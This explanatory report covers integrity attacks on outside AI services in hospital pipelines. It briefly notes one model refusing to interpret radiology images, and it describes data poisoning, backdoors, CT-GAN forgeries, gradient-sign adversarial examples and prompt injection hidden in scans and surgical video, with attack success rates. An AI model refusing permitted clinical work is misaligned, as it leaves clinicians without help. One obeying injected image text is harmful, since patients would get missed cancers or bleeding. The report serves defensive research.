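# Security and Integrity Risks of External AI Services in Clinical Pipelines

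## How hospitals use outside AI services and where these can be attacked

Hospitals and laboratories send patient data to artificial intelligence (AI) software run by outside companies, called vendors. For example, a service may receive a chest scan and return a warning about a possible blood clot, or receive a patient's chart and return a one-page summary. Hospital software sends requests to the service and gets answers through an application programming interface (API). Vendors often run these services on computers that belong to another company.

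An outside AI service is usually a black box, meaning that its user sees the inputs and outputs but not the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers), its training data or its internal state. A tester with white-box access can read the weights and follow the model's internal activations as it processes a case. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on medical AI, reports that clinicians usually have only black-box access to the systems they work with. A hospital that rents a service has much the same limited access.

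Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, availability and integrity. A leaked scan is a failure of confidentiality, and a server outage is a failure of availability. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, the model or the result without authorization. Staff notice an outage within minutes, but a clinician may act on an altered result because it can look exactly like a correct one.

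### How many hospitals use these services

The most recent national figures come from the United States. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals that ran from April to October 2025. They estimate that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI, which writes new text, and 69% used predictive AI, which sorts patients or scores their risk. The most common use, at 73%, was ambient documentation, in which software records the consultation and drafts the note. About 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images.

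Hospitals get most of this software from outside companies. Among hospitals with any AI, 88% had tools from a third-party developer and 75% had tools from their electronic health record vendor. The survey did not ask where each tool runs, so these figures do not show how many hospitals send data off-site.

Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown fast, though the growth is easy to overstate. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024, counting only tools built into the health record. By the same measure, the share was 61% in 2025, so use roughly doubled in a year. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of doctors surveyed used AI professionally, double the share in 2023.

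Many hospitals test the AI they buy. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had checked the accuracy of at least some models, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after installation. Only 58% had evaluated or monitored most or all of their models after installation. These checks compare a batch of predictions with what happened to the patients, so they can expose a model that is wrong too often but are poorly suited to finding one altered result among thousands of good ones.

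### A CT scan

*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) documents the full route of a scan at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, where software measured signs of fatty liver on routine abdominal CTs. The scanner sends its images to the PACS, the hospital system that stores and distributes medical images. The images are in DICOM, the standard format, which stores each picture with labels such as the patient's identity and the slice thickness. Once a technologist marks the scan complete, the image archive selects studies with the right procedure code and has the PACS send them over a private connection to a server in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

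A program on that server checks that the scan suits the algorithm. The algorithm then outlines the liver and spleen and calculates the average density of each. Pictures with the organs coloured in go back to the hospital's PACS, where the radiologist can inspect them. The density figures go to the reporting software, which uses them to fill in blanks in the radiologist's report.

A radiologist can use the coloured picture to check the liver's outline, but not to check that the number in the report is the one the server calculated. The report template treats a liver density below 40 Hounsfield units (the CT scale of density) as a sign of fatty liver, and the livers in the study averaged about 54. Changing 54 to 34 on the way back from the server would make a typical liver appear fatty in the report without altering the picture. The radiologist would have to measure the liver's density by hand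 to detect the change.

Pennsylvania built this system itself and kept detailed logs. Over 60 days the server analysed 991 scans, but only 784 sets of results reached both the PACS and the reporting software. The team used the logs to trace the missing fifth to network errors that occurred in batches. Customers of a commercial service may not have such logs, which would make it hard to tell a network fault from a rejected scan or interference.

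A hospital may see little of how a commercial AI service processes a scan. In February 2025 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared software by the Israeli company Aidoc that looks for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. The process removes the patient's identity, uploads the scan to a cloud server, analyses it and sends an alert to the radiologist's desktop if it detects a suspected clot. In Aidoc's test this took 40 seconds on average. The alert includes a small, low-quality grey preview with the suspected clot unmarked. The hospital knows what it sent and whether an alert came back, but it can't see what happens to the scan in between.

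Removing the patient's identity protects confidentiality but not integrity. It also adds a point of failure, because software must match the returning alert to the right patient.

When no alert arrives, it is hard to tell whether the scan is clear, the software missed a clot or somebody blocked the message. Aidoc's software caught 91.7% of the clots in a test on 498 scans, so it missed about one in twelve. Fake alerts would also be hard to spot, because radiologists who use the product are used to false alarms. The reported share of alerts that are correct is 22%, which fits a setting where about one scan in forty shows a clot. The harm is limited because every scan stays in the normal reading queue and a radiologist must still read the full images. A blocked alert therefore delays the diagnosis, and would cause a missed one only if radiologists came to treat the lack of an alert as a sign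 that the scan is clear.

Other products return more than an alert. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists structured reports, outlines of suspicious areas and "secondary captures", which are finished pictures saved as extra images. Not every PACS viewer can display the first two. If a hospital has only the finished picture, its own software has little to compare with the original scan.

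### A list of genetic variants

Sequencing a patient's DNA produces a file of variants, the places where it differs from a reference sequence. Each line of the file gives a chromosome, a position, the reference letters and the letters found instead. A whole genome yields millions of variants, so laboratories use annotation services to make sense of them. The service matches each variant to a gene, works out whether it changes a protein, and looks up how common it is and what databases record about its link to disease. It may add a score from a variant-effect predictor, a model that rates how likely a variant is to disturb a gene's function. Laboratory software then filters the list, and a specialist reviews what is left.

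The laboratory keeps its own copy of the variants, and the service holds the copy it received. The service returns a table, sometimes with version numbers for the databases and the predictor, but the laboratory cannot see whether the service used those versions. The laboratory can recalculate a score only if the predictor's developers have released the model or a table of its scores. Some developers have, which makes this request easier to check than the other two.

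The weak point in genomic variant analysis is the filter, which can discard a variant with a falsely harmless score before anyone sees it. Nobody routinely rereads the millions of discarded lines the way a radiologist reads every scan. Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. A variant's position has meaning only relative to a particular version of the reference genome, so a file labelled with the wrong version can come back with plausible annotations for the wrong positions.

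### A clinical note

A nurse taking over a patient might ask for a summary of the chart. Software in the health record collects the relevant notes and combines them with a prompt, the written instructions for the task. It sends both through an API to a large language model, which generates text in response to text. The vendor's server may add instructions that the hospital never sees. The model generates a summary, and the software displays it or files it as a draft.

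Encryption protects the request only as it travels from one machine to the next. If a server along the way decrypts the request to route, log or filter it, that server can read and change the note. The hospital, the maker of the summary tool, the operator of any such server and the company running the model may therefore all hold the note at some point.

The hospital can see its own notes and the reply. Its staff also know the exact prompt if they wrote the software, but may not if they bought a finished product. The reply usually includes a model name, but the server attaches it, so it does not prove which model produced the reply. Sending the request again provides little further evidence, because language models often word the same answer differently from one run to the next.

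The reader is therefore the main check. A doctor who has just examined the patient may well spot an invented symptom in a draft note, but someone who reads a summary to avoid reading the chart will probably struggle to notice that it omits an allergy. This second situation is common. Richwine and colleagues found that 33% of US hospitals used AI to summarise charts for nursing handoffs, and 26% used it to summarise them when a patient arrived from another setting.

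### The suppliers behind the vendor

A hospital's AI service often involves more companies than the one named on the contract. Aidoc's embolism software runs on a cloud server, and the device that the FDA cleared is only the analysis module. A separate "image communication platform" fetches the scans and delivers the alerts. FDA (2026) cleared a later Aidoc product that flags eleven conditions, including appendicitis and pelvic fracture. It uses a model fine-tuned from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. A vendor may build its own foundation model or use another company's, but in either case a flaw in that model can carry over into everything developers build on it.

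Hospitals also add intermediaries, such as the "vendor-neutral" platforms described in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, which pass scans from a hospital's imaging systems to a range of AI applications and return the outputs. This is convenient because one connection replaces many, but an intruder on the platform could reach the traffic of every application behind it.

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that most developers cannot afford to train a large language model from scratch, so many adapt an open-source one from a public repository such as Hugging Face. An attacker can upload a tampered copy that scores as well as the original on standard tests. Developers also depend on software libraries, which are ready-made packages of code that they build into their products. Even Pennsylvania's home-built system relies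 on Microsoft's cloud and on open-source libraries for handling DICOM files.

A hospital typically has no contract with its vendor's suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that hospitals often do not know who these suppliers are.

### Where a result can be corrupted

All three requests involve the same four parts: the input, the model and its training data, the system that runs the model, and the returned output.

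At the input, an attacker can forge part of a scan or use a man-in-the-middle attack, which intercepts and alters data travelling between two systems. An attacker can also craft an adversarial example (an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output) or use prompt injection (text placed in the input that the model follows as an instruction, against the user's intention). The attackers in the security survey by Chang and colleagues include patients who falsify data they supply to move up a waiting list for surgery, and clinicians who manipulate results to bill for unnecessary treatment. Researchers have studied attacks at the input the most, and 43.8% of the studies in the survey concern adversarial examples. A hospital is also most likely to detect an attack at the input, provided that it kept a clean copy of the data from before the change.

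An attacker can poison the model's training data, corrupting it to change how the trained model behaves, or tamper with the model's weights directly. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Any of these attacks can happen years before the hospital signs a contract. Poisoning may require very little bad data. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training text made a language model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. Accuracy tests are unlikely to detect a backdoor, because the test cases are unlikely to contain the trigger.

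Serving covers the machines, settings and software that load the model and feed it requests. The attacks and abuses at this stage are model substitution, which means answering requests with a different model from the one named and billed, and tampering with the server's software or with the hidden instructions it adds to each prompt. Research on medical AI overlooks these threats. According to Chang and colleagues, security researchers typically assume that the company hosting a model is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it might pry into patient data but leaves the model intact. A hospital that assumes the same has no reason to check which model answered, and black-box access gives it few ways to do so.

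An attacker who controls part of the channel that returns results from the vendor to the hospital can change a finding or a number, block an alert, or attach a genuine result to the wrong patient. The vendor's model has still worked correctly, and the vendor's logs, if nobody has altered them, contain the right answer. Someone would have to compare those logs with the hospital's record to discover the discrepancy.

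## Scans altered before the AI reads them

A scan crosses the hospital's own network before it goes to a vendor, and someone with access to that network can alter the image. A radiologist might notice some changes, such as an added tumour, but a change too faint for anyone to see can still make an AI model give the wrong answer.

### Adding and removing tumours

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) presents software that automatically adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them. Nodules are small round growths that are usually harmless when under 8 mm across, but larger ones may be cancer.

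The software uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two neural networks during training. A generator makes fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, which forces the generator to make better fakes. Mirsky and colleagues blanked out the middle of small cubes of scanned lung tissue and trained the generator to fill the gap. They trained one version only on cubes with nodules at least 10 mm across, so it fills any gap with a large nodule, and another on cubes with specks under 3 mm, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue. Because the generator works from the surrounding tissue, a fake nodule joins the nearby airways and lung wall much as a real one would. The program then pastes the cube back into the scan and adds noise to match its grain.

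None of this required hospital data. The training data came from a free public collection of 888 scans, and each GAN took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

With a hospital's permission, the team also tested whether an intruder could intercept scans on their way to the PACS. They connected a small computer between the CT scanner and the PACS network, scanned a medical dummy and captured the images. The scanner sent one copy unencrypted and another through a channel that was supposed to be encrypted, but the image data in the second copy was still readable.

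The hospital's PACS supplier, whose software had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its other customers did not encrypt this traffic either, because "it is not common practice". Many old scanners and databases cannot handle encryption, and some hospitals assume that a network with no direct connection to the internet does not need it.

The problem appears to persist. SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (2026) reports that Dahvid Schloss, who tests security by imitating attackers, found that MRI machines often shared a network with the guest Wi-Fi and that patient data travelled unencrypted. These findings come from one tester's experience, not a survey. Encrypting data in transit would not protect against an intruder inside the archive. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a widely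 used imaging product was recalled that November over a security flaw.

If an intruder alters a scan before it reaches the PACS, the hospital stores the false version and sends it to the outside AI vendor. A secure connection to the vendor cannot prevent this, and comparing the two copies will not reveal it because they match. If the intruder alters only the copy that goes to the vendor, the radiologist still has the true scan.

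### How many readers the fakes fooled

Mirsky and colleagues added nodules to 30 scans, removed them from another 30, and left 20 untouched, half of which showed real cancer. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read all 80 without knowing the purpose of the study. The team also ran the scans through the AI model that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017. All the scans came from the public collection, so the reading test and the hospital break-in were separate demonstrations.

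The radiologists made only one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of their readings of scans with added nodules and judged that a third of these nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the software had removed the nodules, they declared the patient healthy 94% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but in 81 of 90 readings (90%) according to its results table. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise near one removed nodule.

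The AI model did no better, reporting cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules. The paper describes the model as completely fooled, but its results show that the model still detected cancer in four of the 30 scans with nodules removed.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fakes among 20 more scans. Added nodules still fooled them 60% of the time, and removals 87%. The paper also gives figures of 70% and 90%, which appear to combine the same readings with the AI model's results. Each rate is based on only five altered scans, so all are rough estimates.

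The warning also led the radiologists to call genuine findings fake, and dismissing a real tumour has the same effect as an attacker removing it from the scan. The radiologists had little confidence in their answers.

The radiologist and the AI service can't check each other when both read the same altered scan. If they agree on a wrong diagnosis, their agreement makes it look better supported.

### Changes too small to see

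An adversarial example leaves the anatomy alone and exploits the way a model combines thousands of pixels into one answer. Let x be the original image, with each pixel scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker submits

x′ = x + d, where every pixel's change satisfies |dᵢ| ≤ e.

The limit e keeps the change invisible. If e is 0.01, no pixel moves by more than 1% of the range from black to white. The standard way to choose d in a single step is the gradient-sign method:

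d = e · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is when the true diagnosis is y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so every pixel changes by the full allowance in whichever direction increases the loss.

A simple model shows why tiny changes to a scan can alter the AI's output. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A 512 by 512 CT slice has 262,144 pixels. If the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001 and the attacker can change each pixel by at most e = 0.01, each pixel can shift the score by only 0.00001 on average. But the attacker can choose the changes so that they all move the score in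 the same direction, for a total shift of 262,144 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 2.6.

A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a score of about 2.2. Subtracting 2.6 leaves about −0.4, or a probability of about 0.40. If the threshold for reporting disease is 0.5, the diagnosis changes from disease to no disease.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because the upward and downward shifts nearly cancel. If all the weights had the same absolute size, noise would typically move the score by about 0.005, roughly 1/500 as much as the attack. A model can therefore pass every test with grainy or imperfect scans and still be easy to attack.

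Deep networks are not linear, so the best direction changes as the image changes. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and trimming any change that exceeds e. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) used 20 such steps with e set to 0.02. They attacked three models they had built to resemble the best published ones. The models detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin.

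| Accuracy of the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, made on a stand-in model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, made on a stand-in model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Visible patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

An accuracy of 0% is much worse than guessing. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When scans were altered with invisible changes developed on a stand-in model, AUROC fell below 0.1 for all three tasks, which means the models almost always ranked sick patients below healthy ones.

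The patches in the table, by contrast, are small printed-looking patterns that anyone can see, and the same patch works on any image. Finlayson and colleagues point out that somebody could attach one to a camera lens. The image would then be corrupted before the file existed, so a later check for changes to the file would find none.

### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker with black-box access cannot calculate the gradient, which depends on the model's weights, and has to find a substitute.

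An attacker can send the service many slightly different images and compare the answers. If the service returns a probability, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how each change raises or lowers it. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the desired label and move it in small steps towards the real scan, keeping only the steps that preserve the label. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, uses a simplified test of this kind to measure how well clinical models resist attack.

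Finding an effective alteration by querying a commercial service can be slow. Testing the pixels of a single CT slice one at a time would take 262,144 requests. Aidoc's embolism software takes about 40 seconds per scan, so it would need four months to answer that many in sequence. Better methods change many pixels at once and need far fewer requests, but they still produce many nearly identical scans, which a vendor could notice. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) lists query limits among the possible safeguards. The attacker also needs an account, and Chang and colleagues note that patients generally lack one.

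Alternatively, in a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example on a similar model and sends it to the real service once. This often works because models trained on similar tasks tend to share weaknesses. It leaves no trail of failed attempts, but the attacker cannot know in advance whether it will succeed.

The stand-in rows in the table show transfer attacks, and they probably overstate how well an attacker would do. Finlayson and colleagues gave the stand-in the same architecture as its target. An outsider would have to guess the architecture and might not know how the vendor resizes or cleans images before analysis, which can blur a carefully tuned change. But they also note that nearly all the successful medical imaging models of the time were based on a handful of public designs. Vendors that adapt the same few foundation models today may recreate that lack of variety.

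### Newer models and defences

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Their method changes only the background of a scan and is designed to draw the model's attention away from the diseased area. They developed the changes using four public image models, then tested whether the same changes worked on the vision-language models. In one example, a model that had described a possible brain tumour on an MRI scan called the altered version completely normal.

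Ghosh and colleagues had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 1, with high marks for a diagnosis that was wrong but plausible. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL and 0.75 on Qwen, both general open models. It scored a little under 0.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model since replaced by newer ones, and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, a small medical model. They suggest that Gemini and MedVLM-R1 resisted better because they reason step by step before answering. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

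These scores do not measure the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who could change pixels by up to 6% of the brightness range and, in the full attack, alter the accompanying text as well as the image. When only the image was changed, the score on Gemini dropped to 0.26. Attacks can transfer to a closed commercial model, but much less reliably than the near-total failures of 2018 would suggest.

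Cleaning the input with simple methods helped somewhat. When Ghosh and colleagues added random noise or passed images through a network that removes suspicious patterns, the score on Qwen fell to about 0.51. On BioMedLlama-Vision, a specialised medical model, it fell from 0.68 to about 0.32.

A more thorough defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with the correct labels to the training data. Gerhart and Iyangar report that this reduced the success of attacks on a skin-lesion model by 58% but lowered its accuracy on normal images by 12%. Their study is small and some of its figures conflict, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The trade-off itself is well known, and it is awkward in medicine because the loss of accuracy would affect every patient, while the protection would help only those whose scans someone attacks. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based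 Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) also cites evidence that chest X-ray models remain vulnerable after adversarial training and that attacks carry over from one architecture to another.

A hospital cannot retrain a vendor's model, but it can ask how the vendor tested it. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, applied a standard hospital risk analysis to an AI system that reads scans. They scored each possible failure from 1 to 10 for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. A model of unknown robustness received 240 (3 × 8 × 10), the highest total in their example, compared with 120 for human error in interpreting the data and 5 for a hardware failure.

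These scores are expert judgments, not measurements. They also exclude deliberate attacks, which would only raise the total. Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to state which attacks they considered, what they assumed an attacker would know and be able to change, and how the model performed in tests. Without that information, they argue, the hospital has to assume the worst.

Such tests need not be expensive. Eniolade gave AI agents a clinical model, patient data and written instructions for a security audit that included both gradient-based and label-only attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, for totals of $12 and $8 respectively. The clinical models worked on tables of patient data, which are much simpler than scans. The agents also had the model file, which a vendor has but a hospital renting the service does not. At these prices, cost is a poor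 reason for a vendor to skip the audit.

### Detecting an altered scan

Mirsky and colleagues had to build and train their own forgery software, but general-purpose image generators that anyone can use now make convincing X-rays from a written description. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists from six countries a set of X-rays, half of them made by AI. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the ChatGPT images before they learned the purpose of the study. Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. Years of experience made no difference. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures.

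Those images were entirely synthetic, but an attacker can make a more convincing fake by starting from a real X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two commercial image generators to produce X-rays showing one of four diseases, sometimes from text alone and sometimes from text and a real, normal X-ray. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, caught 56.1% of the text-only images but only 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray. They also wrongly called 7.6% of the genuine X-rays fake.

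That false alarm rate would make routine screening by eye impractical. If one X-ray in a thousand were fake, radiologists with these rates would catch 34 of the 100 fakes among 100,000 X-rays and raise about 7,600 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in 200 would be correct.

The radiologists did better when Wang and colleagues showed them a fake they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease. Comparing a suspicious scan with the patient's earlier ones might help similarly, although the study did not test this.

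Software can look for traces that people miss, but it has trouble with unfamiliar kinds of forgery. In the study by Tordjman and colleagues, GPT-4o was the best AI model at spotting X-rays it had generated itself, with an accuracy of 85.1%. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% on images from a different generator, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Methods from ordinary photography do not transfer easily either. Mirsky and colleagues tried a technique that looks for breaks in a camera's characteristic noise, but it failed on their altered scans because the calculation that builds a CT image changes the noise.

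Two recent datasets address these gaps. *MedForge* (2026) contains about 90,000 forged medical images, in which current image editors added or removed signs of disease. *CTForensics* (2026) covers ten ways of generating CT images and tests detectors on generators that were absent from their training. This is the right test because an attacker is unlikely to choose the generator that the hospital's detector catches most reliably. But even a perfect detector of generated tissue could miss an adversarial example, because all the anatomy in it is real.

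Checking whether the file has changed since it left the scanner is more reliable. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash, a short code calculated from the image, for later comparison. The DICOM format also supports digital signatures, though Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS use them. Neither measure would detect a patch placed on the lens before the image is taken.

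### Whether simpler attacks would do

Someone who can alter a scan usually has easier ways to harm a patient. An intruder in the PACS could delete the scan, swap two patients' images or rewrite the report without using a neural network.

Crude tampering is easier to notice. Mirsky and colleagues tested a simple program that pasted ready-made tumours into scans. One radiologist, who knew about the tampering, identified all ten fakes, which had severed airways and mismatched noise, but also wrongly called three of ten genuine scans fake. By comparison, CT-GAN's nodules fooled readers 60% of the time even after they had been warned. Swapped images are also fairly easy to catch in principle. Finlayson and colleagues note that X-rays and retinal photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones.

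Attackers can easily rewrite a report instead of altering the scan, and many doctors act on the report without opening the scan. But anyone who does open the scan will see that it contradicts the report, whereas an altered scan leads an honest radiologist to write a false report that matches it.

The consequences also depend on whether the attacker adds or removes a tumour. A false tumour usually leads to more tests, so the attacker would have to falsify those too or rely on the fear and disruption the diagnosis causes in the meantime. An erased tumour may lead to no further tests, and radiologists who had been warned of tampering found removals the hardest changes to spot.

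An intruder who controls the hospital's network usually has little need for adversarial examples, which are images with invisible changes that make an AI misread them, because the intruder could simply change the answer on its way back from the vendor. Such images are more useful to someone who supplies images legitimately and has no other access, such as a doctor who must send a photograph to an insurer's AI before the insurer will pay for surgery. A human reviewer would see an ordinary picture of the right patient. If the insurer uses a vision-language model, the doctor may not even need to calculate the invisible changes, because the model may follow instructions hidden as text in the image.

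## Instructions hidden in medical images and surgical video

A vision-language model can read text in an image, which is useful for charts and scanned letters. This ability also lets anyone who can add text to a medical image try to dictate what the model reports. Such an attack is a form of prompt injection, and it takes far less skill than making an adversarial example.

### Why text in an image can steer the model

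A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer by predicting one token at a time. A vision-language model typically cuts an image into small patches and converts each patch into the same kind of numbers it uses to represent tokens. The developer's instructions, the doctor's question and the scan then form a single sequence. Developers can add markers to label each part, but the markers are also tokens. Training makes the model likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

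In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs data as a command. Language models have no such separation, so David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

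An attacker can write an injection as a sentence, without calculating an invisible pixel change, and the same sentence can work on models from different companies. The attacker also doesn't need an account with the AI service. Patients often bring scans from other clinics on a disc, so the text can already be in the file when the hospital receives it.

Text inserted into an image may be a command to report healthy tissue or a false statement, such as a wrong diagnosis printed in a corner. Developers can train models to ignore commands that appear in images. False statements are harder to deal with because much of the text on medical images is true and useful.

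### Cancers reported as healthy tissue

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested injected commands on images from 18 patients with confirmed and clearly visible cancer. They used three images of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic views of the digestive tract, and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a short template, and a doctor judged whether the answer reported the cancer.

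The team injected text instructing the model to overlook the tumour. They placed it in the typed request, in the image itself, or in a separate image sent just before the scan. In the image versions, they also tried tiny letters and nearly black letters on a black background, which people would easily miss. They repeated each test three times, for a total of 594 attacks.

The tests ran between June and September 2024 on four models and excluded a fifth, Google's Gemini 1.5, because it refused to interpret radiology images. The attack success rate here is the share of cancers missed with an attack minus the share missed without one.

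| Model | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

(For Claude 3 Opus, the subtraction gives 35%, slightly more than the published 33%.)

The subtraction matters because the models often missed cancers even without an attack. Reka Core had the highest miss rate under attack, but it also missed 41% of the cancers without one. The attack changed GPT-4o's answers the most, cutting the share of cancers it found from 78% to 11%.

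Eighteen images is a small sample, and repeating a test on the same image adds little independent evidence. Every image also showed cancer, so the study cannot measure how easily injected text would make a model report a tumour that isn't there.

Hiding the text made little difference to the attack's effect on GPT-4o or Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers when the text was conspicuous but only 14% when it was faint. The 14% rate is lower than its miss rate with no attack, so the model probably could not read the faint text. If so, newer models that can read faint text may be easier to attack this way, unless their developers train them to disregard it. Text in a separate, earlier image did less harm overall.

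The attack worked on every type of image, with average success rates ranging from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope slides. The study used three images of each type, and only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant.

Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: adding a reminder to the request that the model should behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, and combining the two. None of these helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder reduced the share of answers that omitted the cancer from 64.8% (35 of 54) to 27.8% (15 of 54). That model missed 17% of cancers without any attack, so the reminder removed most of the attack's effect.

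### False readouts in surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested how false statements affect these models, using 100 clips of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy, most about 30 seconds long. Five of the eight tasks were to say whether a clip showed a sponge, a needle, a specimen bag, bleeding or a polyp. The other three were to name the stage of the operation, rate the surgeon's handling of tissue, and judge whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy well enough to remove a gallbladder safely.

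For the attack, the team added a small box to the top right corner of the video. It looked like the display of an automatic detection system and showed a wrong result. The box appeared in the first frame only, the last frame only, the first half of the clip or the whole clip. The table gives the share of correct answers across all tasks.

| Model | No attack | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
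|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best both before and during the attack, and it sometimes warned that the text did not match the video. The study's abstract calls OpenAI's o4-mini-high the most vulnerable, but Qwen's accuracy fell further, and to a lower level, when the box stayed on screen throughout. A false sentence in the typed request had a similar effect, cutting accuracy to between 0.21 and 0.45.

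A single altered frame lowered every model's accuracy, and longer exposure did more harm. At 25 frames per second, a frame lasts 0.04 seconds, too short a time for a surgeon to read it. Video models often analyse only a sample of the frames, so one altered frame may make up a much larger share of what the model processes than of what the surgeon watches.

In the sponge, needle, bag, bleeding and polyp tasks, every clip contained the target. A model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly, so the accuracy without an attack may overstate the models' ability. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in a separate study of bleeding, with ten clips that showed bleeding and ten that did not.

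The attack could make the models miss bleeding or detect bleeding that wasn't there. A box falsely indicating no bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate from 100% to 77% and Qwen's from 100% to 42%. A box falsely indicating bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 90% to 67% and Qwen's from 70% to 3%.

The team also disguised the false all-clear as a routine equipment readout or shrank it to small red letters. Both changes weakened the attack on the Gemini models, which still detected at least 83% of the bleeding. The fake readout worked as well as the obvious box against o4-mini-high, which detected bleeding only half the time in both cases.

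Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably protect them. They had to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. Without an attack, both Gemini models got every step right. With the false all-clear on screen, all four models made mistakes in both the steps and the verdict. They judged colour fairly well but often got flow and quantity wrong, and o4-mini-high got quantity right in only 33% of its answers.

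Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text corrupts how the model perceives the scene before it decides. But the model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. It could have adopted the answer in the box first and then described the scene to match. In either case, a doctor who checks the reasoning may find a plausible description that supports the wrong answer.

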